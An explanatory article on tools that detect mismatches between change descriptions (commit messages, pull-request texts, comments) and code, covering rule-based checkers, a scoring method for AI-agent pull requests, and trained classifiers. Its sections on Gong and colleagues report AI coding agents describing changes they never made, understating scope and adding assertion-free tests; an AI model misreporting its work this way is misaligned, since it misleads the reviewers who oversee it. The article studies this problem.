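# Automatic detection of inconsistencies between change descriptions and code

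## What a change description claims and how it can be wrong

Programmers keep source code in version-control systems, which store every change with a short text about it. Automatic inconsistency detection uses software to compare that text with the code and find where they disagree. The problem has grown with AI coding agents, which write both the code and the description of their changes. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, 2026) cites counts of over 932,000 code proposals by such agents in over 116,000 repositories, far more than people could check by hand. Detection methods include hand-written rules, trained classifiers, prompts for large language models (LLMs), and tests that run the code.

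### An example

A commit is one saved change to a codebase. It consists of a message and a diff, which lists the lines that the change adds and removes. In the invented diff below, a minus sign marks a removed line and a plus sign marks an added one. Unmarked lines are unchanged.

```diff
--- a/download.py
+++ b/download.py
 def fetch(url):
     # Gives up after 30 seconds.
-    response = http.get(url, timeout=30)
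+    for attempt in range(3):
+        response = http.get(url, timeout=5)
+        if response.ok:
+            break
     return response.body
```

The author's message reads:

> Try each download up to three times. Log a warning after each failed attempt. The file server often returns errors at peak hours.

The first sentence of the message is true, because the loop makes up to three attempts and stops at the first success. The second is false, because none of the new lines writes to a log. The diff contains no evidence for or against the third. The message also leaves out that the time limit drops from 30 seconds to 5, which could make slow but working downloads fail.

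The line that starts with a hash sign is a code comment, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. It became false in this commit because the author changed the limit without updating the comment.

A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into a codebase, with a title and description for reviewers. Gong, Pinna and colleagues call this description the primary channel to reviewers in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026). Commit messages and pull-request texts are both change descriptions, and a mismatch between a change description and its diff is a message-code inconsistency.

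### What authors put in them

Developers are usually advised to describe what they changed and why. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Linux kernel project requires both. According to *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025), the "what" can summarize the object that changed (a renamed method, say), illustrate what the code does, or explain how the implementation works. The "why" covers objectives, requirements and necessity.

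*The Value of Effective Pull Request Description* (Pirouzkhah, Wurzel Gonçalves and Bacchelli, 2026) reviewed 22 practitioner guides and identified eight elements they recommend for a pull-request description: the purpose of the change, the reason it is necessary, an explanation of the code, a link to the related issue (an entry in the project's list of bugs and requests), the type of feedback the author wants, an order for reading the files, an explanation of the tests, and screenshots. The study then looked for most of these elements in about 80,000 pull requests from a 2019 archive, which predates AI agents. About 55% explained the code, about as many stated a purpose, and 14% explained the tests. A checker has to skip requests for feedback and suggested reading orders because they make no claim about the code.

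### Four kinds of error

A contradiction is a statement that conflicts with what the code does. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a language model wrote the message "nomad: fix peers.json recovery for protocol version 3" for a change to Nomad, a program that schedules jobs across servers. The change adds support for versions below 3, and a condition in the diff restricts the new code to those versions.

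An over-claim describes something the code does not contain, such as the warning log above. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) reports one in the documentation of pandas, a Python library for data analysis. According to the documentation, one function records each successful use of a calculation engine, but the code only sets a test flag and empties a list.

An omission, where the description leaves out something significant in the code, can do more harm than a false statement. Zhang and colleagues cite the 2018 attack on event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. For several months, nobody noticed that a commit whose message described a routine update had added a dependency with a hidden backdoor for stealing Bitcoin wallet keys.

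It is hard to decide which omissions are "significant", because nearly every description is shorter than its diff and so leaves something out. Xu and colleagues give a harmless case from Tesseract, a text-recognition program, where the documentation of one function does not mention that the function moves to the start of a list before it reads an element. A caller does not need to know this. They therefore separate incompleteness from incorrectness (contradictions and over-claims), which probably means that somebody made a mistake, and their tool DocPrism is designed to report only incorrectness. For change descriptions, that policy would miss omissions that a reviewer would want to know about, such as the new time limit in the example, which is one number in one line.

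The fourth kind of error, wrong purpose, is a false account of why the author made the change. The rest of the description may be accurate. Zhang and colleagues discuss a commit to the database Apache Doris that removes a debugging line from a function that reports a byte count. The altered message in their benchmark gives the purpose as improved monitoring, but the original commit shows that the purpose was to fix a bug the debugging line could cause. The models they tested failed to detect the error. This mistake is understandable, because the removed line could make the function return zero, so removing it plausibly does make the count more reliable.

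Researchers have named these errors differently. Zhang and colleagues created false commit messages by altering true ones using seven rules, each of which produces one type of inconsistency. Gong and colleagues sorted faulty pull-request descriptions written by AI agents into eight types. The three most common types were phantom changes, understated scope and placeholder text.

| Kind of error | Xu and colleagues, on documentation | Zhang and colleagues, on commit messages | Gong and colleagues, on pull requests |
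|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | Direct mismatch | Function name, file name, component and operation mutations | Not among the three commonest types |
| Over-claim | Over-promise | Feature adding mutation | Phantom changes |
| Omission | Under-promise | Feature missing mutation | Scope understated |
| Wrong purpose | No category | Purpose mutation | Not among the three commonest types |

Some of these placements are judgement calls. A message that names the wrong file counts as a contradiction because the change it describes exists, but in a different file. It could also be called an over-claim, since the diff never touches the named file. Placeholder text, such as a description that says only "I'm starting to work on it", has no row of its own and amounts to an extreme omission.

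A mismatch also doesn't show whether the description or the code is wrong. Xu and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the highest index plus one, according to its documentation, but whose code returns just the highest index. Without detailed knowledge of the project, nobody can tell whether the documentation is wrong or the code has a bug. The developer who made the download commit may similarly have written the logging code but forgotten to save it. Gong and colleagues advise people who use coding agents to check that the agent actually committed its changes.

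### Comments describe one version, change descriptions describe two

Most research on text that disagrees with code concerns comments and documentation, and Zhang and colleagues argue that its methods do not transfer directly to commit messages. A change description describes the difference between two versions of the code, whereas a comment describes a single version.

Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *CCISOLVER*, put the comment problem into a formula. An edit turns a method *M* (a named block of code) into *M′*, and the old comment *C* is inconsistent with the result if

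*f*(*M′*) ≠ *g*(*C*),

where *f*(*M′*) is the actual behaviour of the new code and *g*(*C*) is the meaning of the comment. The old version *M* does not appear in this condition. It is useful as a clue, since it shows what has just changed, and a just-in-time checker, which runs at the moment of the edit, has it to hand. A post hoc checker sees only one finished version and its comment.

The meaning of a change description has to match the step from *M* to *M′*, so its consistency depends on the old version as well as the new one. Someone who saw only the new `fetch` function could confirm that it tries three times, but could not tell whether this commit added the loop.

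Unlike a commit message, a code comment can start out true and become false when the code changes. In an example that Zhong and colleagues take from the Java library spring-data-mongodb, developers changed a method to handle `Document` objects, but the comment above it still refers to the older type, `DBObject`. A commit message cannot go out of date like this because the two versions it describes never change, so any error in it was there when the author saved it. Pull-request descriptions fall in between, because they can go out of date if the author adds commits after writing them.

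### Which evidence settles which claim

When Liu and colleagues labelled machine-written messages by hand, they used an "Unsure" label for cases that needed fact-checking against the particular project. The label reflects a distinction that Maynez and colleagues drew in 2020 for machine-written summaries, between text that contradicts its source and text that cannot be confirmed from the source. Because an unconfirmed claim may well be true, it helps to sort claims by where the evidence for them would be.

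The diff alone is enough to check claims about files, names and operations (what the author added, removed or renamed). If a message reads "add X" and the diff deletes X, the message is wrong. The claim about the warning log is almost as easy to check, because the new lines contain no logging call. If they called a helper function from another file, the diff would not be enough, because the helper might do the logging.

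Other claims can be checked only against the rest of the repository. "Remove an unused function" is true only if no other code calls the function, so a checker has to search for callers. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes to label each function their tool flagged, and the longer cases were usually those where they had to read code outside the function. Leaving out even a few lines can mislead a checker. In one test by Zhang and colleagues, a model that saw only the changed lines of a commit raised a false objection about its scope because the excerpt didn't include the line that created the object in question.

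Checking a claim about behaviour, speed or passing tests requires running the code, or at least seeing the recorded result of a run. Readers can work out simple behaviour from a short diff, as with the three attempts, but they cannot measure a speed-up that way. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) compares 1,129 performance-related pull requests by AI agents with 1,129 by people. Both groups reported some validation about equally often (82% and 81%). Where they did, agents relied mainly on static reasoning, which means arguing from the code without running it, in 51% of cases, against 39% for people, who cited benchmarks more often. *VeeReview* (2026) points out that fluent text does not establish that any verification took place, and recommends checking statements about automated test runs against the recorded outcomes.

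A claim such as "Add tests for the download loop" is partly about files and partly about what the tests verify. The diff settles whether test files were added. But a test verifies something only if it contains assertions, which are statements that compare a result with the expected one and fail when they differ. Banik warns that test files without explicit assertions run the code but verify nothing, so a count of test files overstates how much was checked.

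Some claims have no evidence in the code at all. If a description says that the file server returns errors at peak hours, the evidence would be in the server's logs. Purposes are often specific to a project, and Zhang and colleagues consider some of them impossible to infer from the diff. Code can occasionally refute a stated purpose, as when a change meant to speed up a program only corrects a spelling mistake in a comment, but it can rarely confirm one. A linked issue may help, if the author supplied one.

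Even finding the statements of motive is hard for a model. Pirouzkhah and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, mark which elements each description contained, and compared the results with human labels on 100 descriptions. Only 30% of the descriptions that the model marked as giving a reason for the change were also labeled that way by humans, compared with an average of 85% across all elements. The researchers dropped this element from their analysis. Newer models may do better.

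### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose someone runs a checker on 1,000 change descriptions, and people then determine whether each description matches its code. The numbers are invented.

| | Really inconsistent | Really consistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are inconsistent: 80 of 170, or 47%.
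- The detection rate is the share of inconsistent items that the checker flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Many papers call it recall or sensitivity.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of consistent items that the checker flags: 90 of 900, or 10%. Papers often give the remainder instead, here 90%, under the name specificity.
- The flag rate is the share of all items that the checker flags: 170 of 1,000, or 17%.
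- The base rate is the share of all items that really are inconsistent: 100 of 1,000, or 10%.

The detection rate and the false-alarm rate each use a single column, so a change in the mix of true and false descriptions need not affect them. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with the base rate.

Precision also takes less work to measure than detection rate, because people have to label only the items the checker flagged and not the ones it passed. On their main dataset, Xu and colleagues labelled only what DocPrism had flagged, so they could report its precision there but not its detection rate.

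Studies differ in what they count as a correct detection. Zhang and colleagues count a verdict of "inconsistent" on an inconsistent commit as correct whatever reason the model gives. Xu and colleagues require the tool to identify at least one real mismatch. If a checker flagged the download commit because it wrongly classified the first sentence as false, the verdict would count as correct only under the first rule.

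They also differ in what they call inconsistent. Gong and colleagues labelled pull requests as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned, but counted the partially aligned ones as aligned when they estimated how common the problem is. The download message, with one false sentence out of three, could easily have been labelled partially aligned, and then it would not have counted as inconsistent in that estimate.

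## Rule-based checks of text against code

The simplest checkers look for one narrow kind of statement and ignore the rest of the text. They extract the statement from the text, extract the corresponding fact from the code, and compare the two. For example, a program could find the words "add tests" in a commit message, list the files in the diff, and raise an alert if none of them is a test file.

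Interpreting the text is usually the hard part of a rule-based check. For example, a rule that searches for the word "test" to find descriptions that say tests were added would miss "cover the retry loop" and wrongly match "this tests whether the server is up". A stricter pattern raises fewer false alarms but misses more errors. Researchers developed most of these checkers for comments and documentation, but Gong and colleagues applied the approach to pull requests in 2026.

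### Locking rules in comments

A lock stops two parts of a program from changing the same data at the same moment, and programmers leave comments about which code has to take it. iComment, a tool from 2007, checked such comments in Linux, Mozilla, Wine (which runs Windows programs on other systems) and the Apache web server.

According to Xu and colleagues' paper on DocPrism, the earlier tool iComment picked out comments with imperative words such as "must" and "should". It then used further keywords, such as "lock" and "acquire", to keep only rules about locking and calling functions. Developers also had to list the functions related to locks, according to Shape of Code, a blog about source code.

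Tan's *iComment* gives an example from the Linux kernel. According to a comment above the function `ata_dev_select`, the caller is responsible for locking, but another function called it without holding a lock. Linux developers confirmed the bug. In Mozilla's code, a comment requires callers of `ConvertToSID` to hold a lock. Tan classifies this as a bad comment, which could lead a programmer to introduce a new bug.

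In total, iComment extracted 1,832 rules and found 60 real inconsistencies, 33 of them faults in the code and 27 in the comments. Of its alerts, 38.8% were false, which implies about 98 alerts and a precision of 61%. Precision can be this far below the accuracy of rule extraction, which was at least 90.8%, because a correct rule raises no alert when the code follows it, whereas a misread rule often does. If just 3% of the rules were wrong, those 55 rules could produce all 38 false alerts.

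### Limits on a function's inputs

Later tools checked only narrow patterns. @tComment checks comments about null (empty) values by running the code. Two more recent tools use a language model to interpret the text and conventional software to compare it with the code.

*Leveraging Large Language Model to Assist Detecting Rust Code Comment Inconsistency* (Zhang, Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents RustC4, a tool for the programming language Rust. Comments in Rust often warn that a function will "panic", or stop with an error, on certain inputs. RustC4 uses a language model to turn these warnings into three types of constraints: the range of a number, whether a collection may be empty, and which positions in a list are valid. Program analysis software then examines the code to check whether it enforces them. On a dataset from 12 large projects, RustC4 found 177 of 180 inconsistent comment-code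 pairs.

MPChecker deals with a harder kind of statement, where the permitted value of one input depends on another input. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Multi-parameter Constraint Errors in Python Data Science Library API Documentation*, found one such error in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning. The documentation of the function `lars_path` told users who leave out the input `X` that they must supply another input, `Gram`. The code did the reverse:

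```python
if X is None and Gram is not None:
    raise ValueError(...)
```

A user who followed the documentation would get an error message. MPChecker detects this as follows:

1. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, reads the documentation and writes the constraint as a logical formula, roughly "if `X` is missing, `Gram` is present".
2. A technique called symbolic execution explores the function with unknowns in place of actual inputs. For each route through the code, it records the conditions under which the program takes that route. One route here has the condition "`X` is missing and `Gram` is present", and it ends in an error.
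3. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of formulas can all be true at once, compares the documented constraint with each route. The constraint should be compatible with routes that end normally and incompatible with routes that end in errors. Here it is compatible with an error route, so MPChecker raises an alert.

The scikit-learn developers corrected the documentation, which now tells users that `Gram` must be missing too.

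The first step is the weak point because GPT-4 sometimes miscopies constraints; in a test on 72, it wrote 66 correctly. MPChecker therefore measures how closely the formula resembles the nearest conditions in the code, on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure combines the similarity of names and values, based on spelling, with the similarity of the comparison signs. An earlier version of the work, *Detecting Multi-Parameter Constraint Inconsistencies in Python Data Science Libraries* (2024), sets the similarity of "<" and ">" at 0.5 and that of "<" and "<=" at 0.82. If a formula conflicts with the code but the overall similarity is above 0.85, MPChecker treats the conflict as a GPT-4 error and discards the result. In one such case, GPT-4 had written `samples` and `features` where the documentation had `n_samples` and `n_features`. This filter could also hide a real spelling mistake in the documentation,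 and Xu, Xie and colleagues concede that no definitive rule distinguishes such mistakes from GPT-4's errors.

MPChecker was tested on a benchmark of 216 constraints, produced by altering true ones, of which 126 were inconsistent with the code. It found 117 of the 126 and raised two false alarms. The MPChecker paper reports 92.8% as the precision, but that is the detection rate (117 of 126). The precision is 117 of 119, or 98%, which agrees with the DocPrism paper, which lists both RustC4 and MPChecker at above 95%. The precision is high partly because more than half of the benchmark was wrong by design. Real documentation contains far fewer errors, so false alarms would make up more of the alerts.

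On real libraries, developers confirmed 11 of the 14 inconsistencies reported to them. Two of the other three were false alarms because the code that enforced the constraint was in a different file. The nine inconsistencies that MPChecker missed on the benchmark similarly depended on functions outside the one it was examining. Following every call to another function would solve this in principle, but the number of paths through the code grows too fast.

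These tools are precise because their scope is narrow. RustC4 handles only Rust, MPChecker handles only Python, and each can detect false statements only about its own types of constraint. *Detecting Code-Comment Inconsistencies in Smart Contracts by Combining LLM and Program Analysis* criticizes existing detectors in general for the same narrowness. Commit messages sometimes state constraints, such as "reject empty lists", but to check them, a tool of this kind would have to examine the code both before and after the commit.

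### Names of functions that no longer exist

Names are easier to extract than constraints. Programmers often put parentheses after a function's name, as in `fetch()`, so a simple pattern can find it in ordinary text. In *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026) used this convention to look for comments in the Linux kernel that mention functions that no longer exist, and they submitted corrections.

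Their tool, ReCite, extracted 83,241 mentions of function names from the kernel's comments and searched the code for each name. It found no matching function for 8,258 of them. Most of these comments were not out of date, however. In 7,177 cases there had been no matching function even when the author wrote the comment. The researchers examined 400 of these to find out why:

| Reason for the missing match | Share of 400 |
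|---|---|
| The name refers to a kernel concept and not a function | 38% |
| The author abbreviated the name or used a wildcard | 28% |
| The function really is missing | 17% |
| The name belongs to something outside the kernel | 11% |
| The function exists but the search missed it | 6% |

About half of the functions that were actually missing were spelling mistakes, and nearly all the rest no longer existed when the author wrote the comment. Based on the hand-checked samples, a checker that flagged every name without a match would have an estimated precision of a little under 25%.

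ReCite uses a rule to find candidates, but much of its precision comes from the code's history and a language model. It keeps only the 1,081 mentions that had a match when the author wrote the comment. The language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then identifies the function each comment referred to and traces it through renamings, splits and deletions. After this stage 869 mentions remained, and ReCite flagged them as out of date. People checked 200 of the 869 and agreed with 178, a precision of 89%.

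Nine of the 22 errors were in comments that record past changes, such as a 1999 note about a change to a function. These comments are supposed to mention old names, and so are commit messages. For example, "rename `load()` to `fetch()`" is correct even though `load()` no longer exists after the commit. A name checker for commit messages would have to accept names from the code before or after the change.

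Sun and colleagues report a detection rate of 98.9%, but it applies only to a sample in which half the mentions were flagged and half were not. Two of the 200 unflagged mentions needed repair. If the same share holds for all 82,372 unflagged mentions, ReCite missed about 820 and correctly flagged roughly 770, so its detection rate is closer to 50%. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, but the 400 examined mentions also suggest a rate lower than reported, with more than 1,000 misspelt or obsolete names likely among the 7,177 that ReCite set aside.

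The alerts can be valuable even when the comment is trivial. One comment explained an early exit from a function by referring to `hw_perf_group_sched_in()`, which developers removed in April 2010. The early exit could no longer happen after that, but its code was still in the kernel version that ReCite examined. Kernel maintainers have accepted 50 of the 75 corrections that the team submitted, including 19 written by hand, and rejected none.

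### A score for pull requests by AI agents

Gong and colleagues needed a method cheap enough to run on 23,247 pull requests by five AI agents. Theirs makes no attempt to extract individual claims. It gives each description a similarity score *s* between 0 and 1, made up of three parts:

*s* = 0.3 *s*ₛ + 0.4 *s*_f + 0.3 *s*ₜ

- *s*ₛ, scope adequacy, measures whether the length of the description suits the number of lines changed.
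- *s*_f, file-type consistency, measures whether the kinds of file that the description mentions, such as tests or documentation, are among the files changed.
- *s*ₜ, task-type alignment, measures whether the wording fits the type of task that the dataset assigns to the pull request, such as a bug fix or a new feature.

File type gets the largest weight because it gives the most concrete evidence. A score below 0.61 means that the pull request is flagged.

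Suppose a description of a bug fix is slightly too short for the change, so its scope score is 0.8. Its wording suits a bug fix, so its task-type score is 1. But it mentions new tests and the diff contains no test files, so its file-type score is 0. The total is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.54,

which is below 0.61, and the pull request is flagged.

With these weights and this threshold, a file-type score of 0 always triggers an alert, because it limits the total to 0.60. If file type and task type both score 1, the total is at least 0.70, so no mismatch in length can trigger an alert. If file type scores 1 and task type scores 0, the description is flagged when its scope score is below 0.7. In practice, the method is close to a rule about file types, with a second rule for descriptions that score poorly on both of the other measures.

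### How accurate the score is

To test the score, two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and the team counted partially aligned ones as aligned. The two labellers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.892 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce). The score flagged 23 of the 42 misaligned pull requests, a detection rate of 54.8%, and eight aligned ones, which gives a precision of 74.2%. With only 31 alerts, the precision is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 86%.

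The team also tried an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. It flagged about 400 of the 600 pull requests with a precision of 8.3%, while picking pull requests at random would have given a precision of about 7%, the share of the sample that was misaligned. Similarity of meaning is probably a poor guide because a false description usually concerns the same subject as the code. Flagging only the pull requests that both methods flagged gave a precision of 76.0%, hardly better than the score alone, and lowered the detection rate to 45.2%.

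The score's reported precision and detection rate are probably somewhat optimistic, because Gong and colleagues measured them on the same 600 labels they used to choose the threshold of 0.61. They chose the value that gave the best F1, a combined measure of the two rates. When they repeated the choice on five different subsets, the best threshold barely moved (0.606 on average). This shows that the threshold is stable, but not how precise the score would be on new pull requests. The threshold may be stable simply because any value just above 0.60 catches every description with a file-type score of 0.

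### How many descriptions it flagged

The score flagged 406 of the 23,247 pull requests, or 1.7%. Gong and colleagues present this as the prevalence of serious inconsistency, but the flagged set includes false positives and leaves out the cases the score missed. If the score's precision of 74.2% and recall of 54.8% hold, about 300 of the 406 flagged descriptions are misaligned, and the total is about 550, or 2.4% of the pull requests.

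The true figure could be higher. Among the 569 unflagged pull requests in the hand-labelled sample, 19 were misaligned. If the same share of all unflagged pull requests were misaligned, there would be about 760 more, and the base rate would be roughly 4.6%. This estimate is less reliable because the researchers selected the sample partly by score and may have included unusually many descriptions just above the threshold. Serious errors are rare on any of these estimates, so even a modest false-alarm rate would produce more false alerts than true ones.

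The flag rate varied greatly between agents:

| Agent | Pull requests | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 | 8.7% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 | 4.5% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 | 0.9% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 | 0.8% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 | 0.4% |

Copilot's rate is about 20 times Devin's, and Copilot accounts for more than half of all flagged pull requests. The result for Claude Code is based on two cases. The pull requests come from AIDev, a dataset published in 2025, so the table covers older versions of these agents. Flag rates varied less by type of task, from 4.0% for chores (routine maintenance) and 3.5% for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does) to 1.0% for both tests and documentation.

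Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of flagged pull requests, against 80.0% of the others. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. This is some evidence that the score detects a real problem, though not necessarily that false descriptions cause rejection. Maintainers accepted only 8 of Copilot's 234 flagged pull requests. Many of those may have been unfinished work, where the agent described code it never committed. Maintainers would reject such a pull request for the missing code, regardless of its description. The gap was much smaller for Codex, at 62.5% against 87.2%.

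### The eight error types

The language model GPT-5.2 drafted a list of eight error types. Two annotators refined the list and then classified 432 faulty descriptions by hand, this time including the partially aligned ones. Phantom changes, where the description claims changes that the author never made, accounted for 45.4%. Understated scope, where the description leaves out significant changes, accounted for 22.0%, and placeholder or incomplete text for 18.8%. The other five types made up the remaining 14%.

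The most common type of error also differed between agents. Phantom changes made up 74.0% of Copilot's errors, while understated scope was the most common error for Cursor (52.8%), Codex (41.9%) and Devin (41.0%). Placeholder text was almost as common among Codex's errors (39.8%). A single checker might therefore do well on one agent's descriptions and badly on another's.

These shares do not show how common each error is in AI-written descriptions generally. The annotators found the 432 cases among 974 pull requests, 374 of which were included only because the score had flagged them. A description that claims to add tests when the pull request contains none gets a file-type score of 0, so the score was certain to flag it. A description that misstated how the code behaves could enter the set only by chance, through the sample of 600. Phantom changes may rank first partly because the score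 is good at finding them.

### Errors that the score cannot detect

None of the three parts of the score depends on what the code does. Replacing every new line in a pull request with a different line in the same file would leave the score unchanged. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the score may miss subtle mismatches and penalize short but accurate descriptions.

The download commit from earlier would almost certainly pass. Its three-sentence message is a reasonable length for a change of a few lines, and the wording suits a bug fix. The message mentions no file types, so it can't fail the file-type test. The false sentence about the warning log doesn't affect the score, and neither does the failure to mention that the author raised the time limit from 5 seconds to 30.

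Even claims about tests are checked only superficially. An agent that adds an empty test file and writes "add tests for the download loop" would receive the full score for file type.

The 54.8% detection rate applies only to descriptions that are clearly misaligned as a whole, so it does not cover failures like the one on the download message. It also does not estimate how often the score would catch a single false sentence in a mostly accurate description.

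## Trained classifiers for outdated code comments

Unlike a rule-based checker, a trained classifier learns from pairs of text and code, each labelled by whether the two agree. Xu and colleagues needed 5 to 15 minutes per function. At that rate, labelling 40,000 examples by hand would take one person roughly two to five years of full-time work. Researchers have therefore taken their labels from version history, mostly for comments on Java methods.

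### Labels from version history

Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code*, built the dataset that most later classifiers use. They searched the histories of 1,518 open-source Java projects for commits that changed a method. Each such commit gives an old comment *C*₁, a new comment *C*₂ and the new code *M*₂. The researchers paired the old comment *C*₁ with the new code *M*₂ and labelled the pair by a simple rule:

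- If the developer edited the comment in the same commit (*C*₁ ≠ *C*₂), the pair is inconsistent.
- If the developer left the comment alone (*C*₁ = *C*₂), the pair is consistent.

The rule assumes that developers edit a comment when a code change has made it false, and otherwise leave it alone. It works well for the method `nodeIds()` in the Apache Ignite project. The comment described the result as an array, but a developer then made the method return a set, so the old comment is wrong about the new code.

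The dataset covers three parts of a Java documentation comment: the summary sentence, the `@param` lines that describe each input, and the `@return` line that describes the result. To exclude comment edits unrelated to the code, the researchers kept an `@param` example only if the name or type of an input had changed. They kept a summary or `@return` example only if the return type or a return statement had changed.

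This produced 21,218 inconsistent pairs and 161,483 consistent ones. The researchers then discarded most of the consistent pairs to make the two classes equal in size, which left 40,688 pairs.

### How the rule mislabels pairs

Developers also edit comments that are accurate. *Code Comment Inconsistency Detection and Rectification Using a Large Language Model*, by Rong, Yu and colleagues, includes a training example whose old comment reads "Parses the given JSON and returns ether a JSONObject or a JSONArry". The new comment only corrects the two spelling mistakes. The rule labels the old comment inconsistent, even though it describes the code correctly.

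The opposite mistake happens when a developer forgets to edit a comment that has become false, like the one about the 30-second limit in the download commit. The rule would label that comment consistent.

To find out how common such mistakes are, one member of Panthaplackel and colleagues' team checked examples from the test set by hand, and rejected 26–28% of those labelled inconsistent and 8–12% of those labelled consistent. Across both classes, 11% of examples were rejected because the label was wrong, 6% because the example was useless (one comment was just "document me"), and 3% because the label was impossible to decide from the method alone.

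Zhong and colleagues later found a higher error rate among the inconsistent labels. Two of them examined 600 pairs labeled inconsistent and found no real inconsistency in 274, or 46%. In 219 of these, the developer had only added or removed detail, for example by shortening "Removes the account with the primary key from the database" to "Removes the account from the database". The rest were spelling corrections, capitalization changes and rewordings. Their error rate is probably higher than the earlier check's because they counted only factual conflicts as inconsistencies. Summary sentences, which resemble commit messages more than the other two parts do, had the highest error rate, at 56%.

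Pairs wrongly labelled consistent are rarer, but they are the ones a checker is supposed to find. If a developer runs a checker just before committing, after updating every comment they noticed was out of date, only the forgotten comments are left to catch, and the rule labels all of those consistent. A classifier that reproduced the dataset's labels perfectly would raise no useful alert at that point. A real classifier may still catch some forgotten comments because they resemble the ones developers did edit. Panthaplackel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce it by using only popular projects, where developers presumably forget less often.

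### The original just-in-time network

The first classifier trained on this dataset takes two inputs, the old comment and the edit to the method. It represents the edit as an ordered list of operations. In an example from the project Alluxio, a developer changed the type of an input called `key`:

| Operation | Code |
|---|---|
| Keep | `public static boolean containsKey(` |
| Replace | `String` with `PropertyKey` |
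| Keep | `key) { return PROPERTIES.containsKey(key` |
| Add | `.toString()` |
| Keep | `); }` |

One part of the network processes the comment and another processes the edit, each converting every word or symbol into a list of numbers that reflects its context. A mechanism called attention then identifies the parts of the edit most relevant to each word of the comment. The final layers combine the results to classify the comment as consistent or inconsistent. In the Alluxio example, the correct label is "consistent" because the comment describes what `key` is for, and the edit didn't change that.

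Panthaplackel and colleagues built three classifiers. One represents the edit as a sequence, one represents it as a syntax tree (a diagram of the code's grammatical structure), and one combines the two. All three improved with hand-made clues, such as whether a word in the comment also occurs in the code. With these clues, their precision was 84–89% and their detection rate 72–78%. On 300 examples with hand-checked labels, the combined classifier reached 92% precision and an 82% detection rate.

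Much simpler methods came close. One rule, which flags a comment whenever it shares a word with the deleted code, had a precision of 74%. The neural networks reached only 56–63% when they were given the new code but not the edit, so on this dataset, information about the edit mattered more than using a neural network.

For `@param` lines, another rule flags any comment that doesn't begin with the name of one of the method's inputs. Its precision was 88% and its detection rate was 89%, not far behind the networks. The rule does this well because every `@param` example in the dataset involves an input with a new name or type. For summary sentences, which have no such format, the networks detected only 57–66% of the inconsistent pairs.

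All of these figures come from data in which half the pairs are labelled inconsistent, compared with 12% before the data was balanced. On the balanced data, the sequence version has a precision of 88% and a detection rate of 73%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 10%. With the original mix, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 50%.

### C4RLLaMA, a fine-tuned language model

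Rong and colleagues built C4RLLaMA by fine-tuning CodeLLaMA, an open language model for code with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of one task.

The input is a question, such as "Is the given code consistent with the corresponding summary?", followed by the code and the comment. In just-in-time mode, the model receives the code change instead of the finished code. The output is a sentence saying whether the code and comment are consistent, plus a corrected comment if they are not.

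The researchers made two adjustments to the training. The verdict is only one word of the output, so they gave it half of the total weight. They also tried to limit the damage from wrong labels, with a technique called label smoothing. The training score for a verdict is

log((1 − *ε*)*P* + *ε*/*K*),

where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the labelled verdict, *K* is the number of words and word fragments in its vocabulary, and *ε* is 0.1. Without the *ε* terms, a model that was certain a label was wrong would have *P* close to 0 and an enormous penalty. The extra term puts a limit on that penalty, so the model has less reason to memorize labels that make no sense. This should help when wrong labels are random. It probably helps less when they follow a pattern, as they do if misspelt comments usually carry the label "inconsistent".

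On the historical dataset, C4RLLaMA had 94.0% precision and an 84.6% detection rate in post hoc mode. In just-in-time mode, its precision was 85.8% and its detection rate 82.6% when it was given the list of operations, compared with 95.9% and 87.3% when it was given an ordinary diff. Rong and colleagues suspect that ordinary diffs worked better because CodeLLaMA had seen many of them in its original training. In a sample of 800, human judges accepted 65.0% of the corrected comments in post hoc mode and 55.9% in just-in-time mode.

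These detection rates are too high for a checker that flags only false comments. If 46% of the pairs labelled inconsistent contain no real mismatch, a checker that flagged only real mismatches, and found all of them, would detect about 54% of the labelled pairs. With the lower error estimate of 26%, it would detect no more than 74%. C4RLLaMA detected 85%, so it has probably learned to flag many comments that are true but that a developer would want to improve.

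### CCISolver and the cleaned dataset

Zhong and colleagues cleaned the historical data before they trained their own system, CCISolver, in 2025:

1. They removed 337 duplicates.
2. They wrote rules to discard pairs in which the developer had only corrected a spelling, changed capital letters, added or removed a small word such as "the", or changed the form of a word.
3. They asked three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B) whether the old comment really conflicted with the new code, and kept a pair only if at least two of them found a conflict.

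The result, CCIBench, has 22,360 pairs. If half of them are inconsistent, as in its test set, then about 55% of the original inconsistent pairs remain, which is close to the 54% that the researchers had judged by hand to be real.

CCIBench's cleaning targets pairs wrongly labelled inconsistent, so comments that developers forgot to update may still be labelled "consistent". The vote also removes any real inconsistency that two of the three language models failed to recognize. CCIBench may therefore be easier than the original data because it has fewer wrong labels and fewer hard cases.

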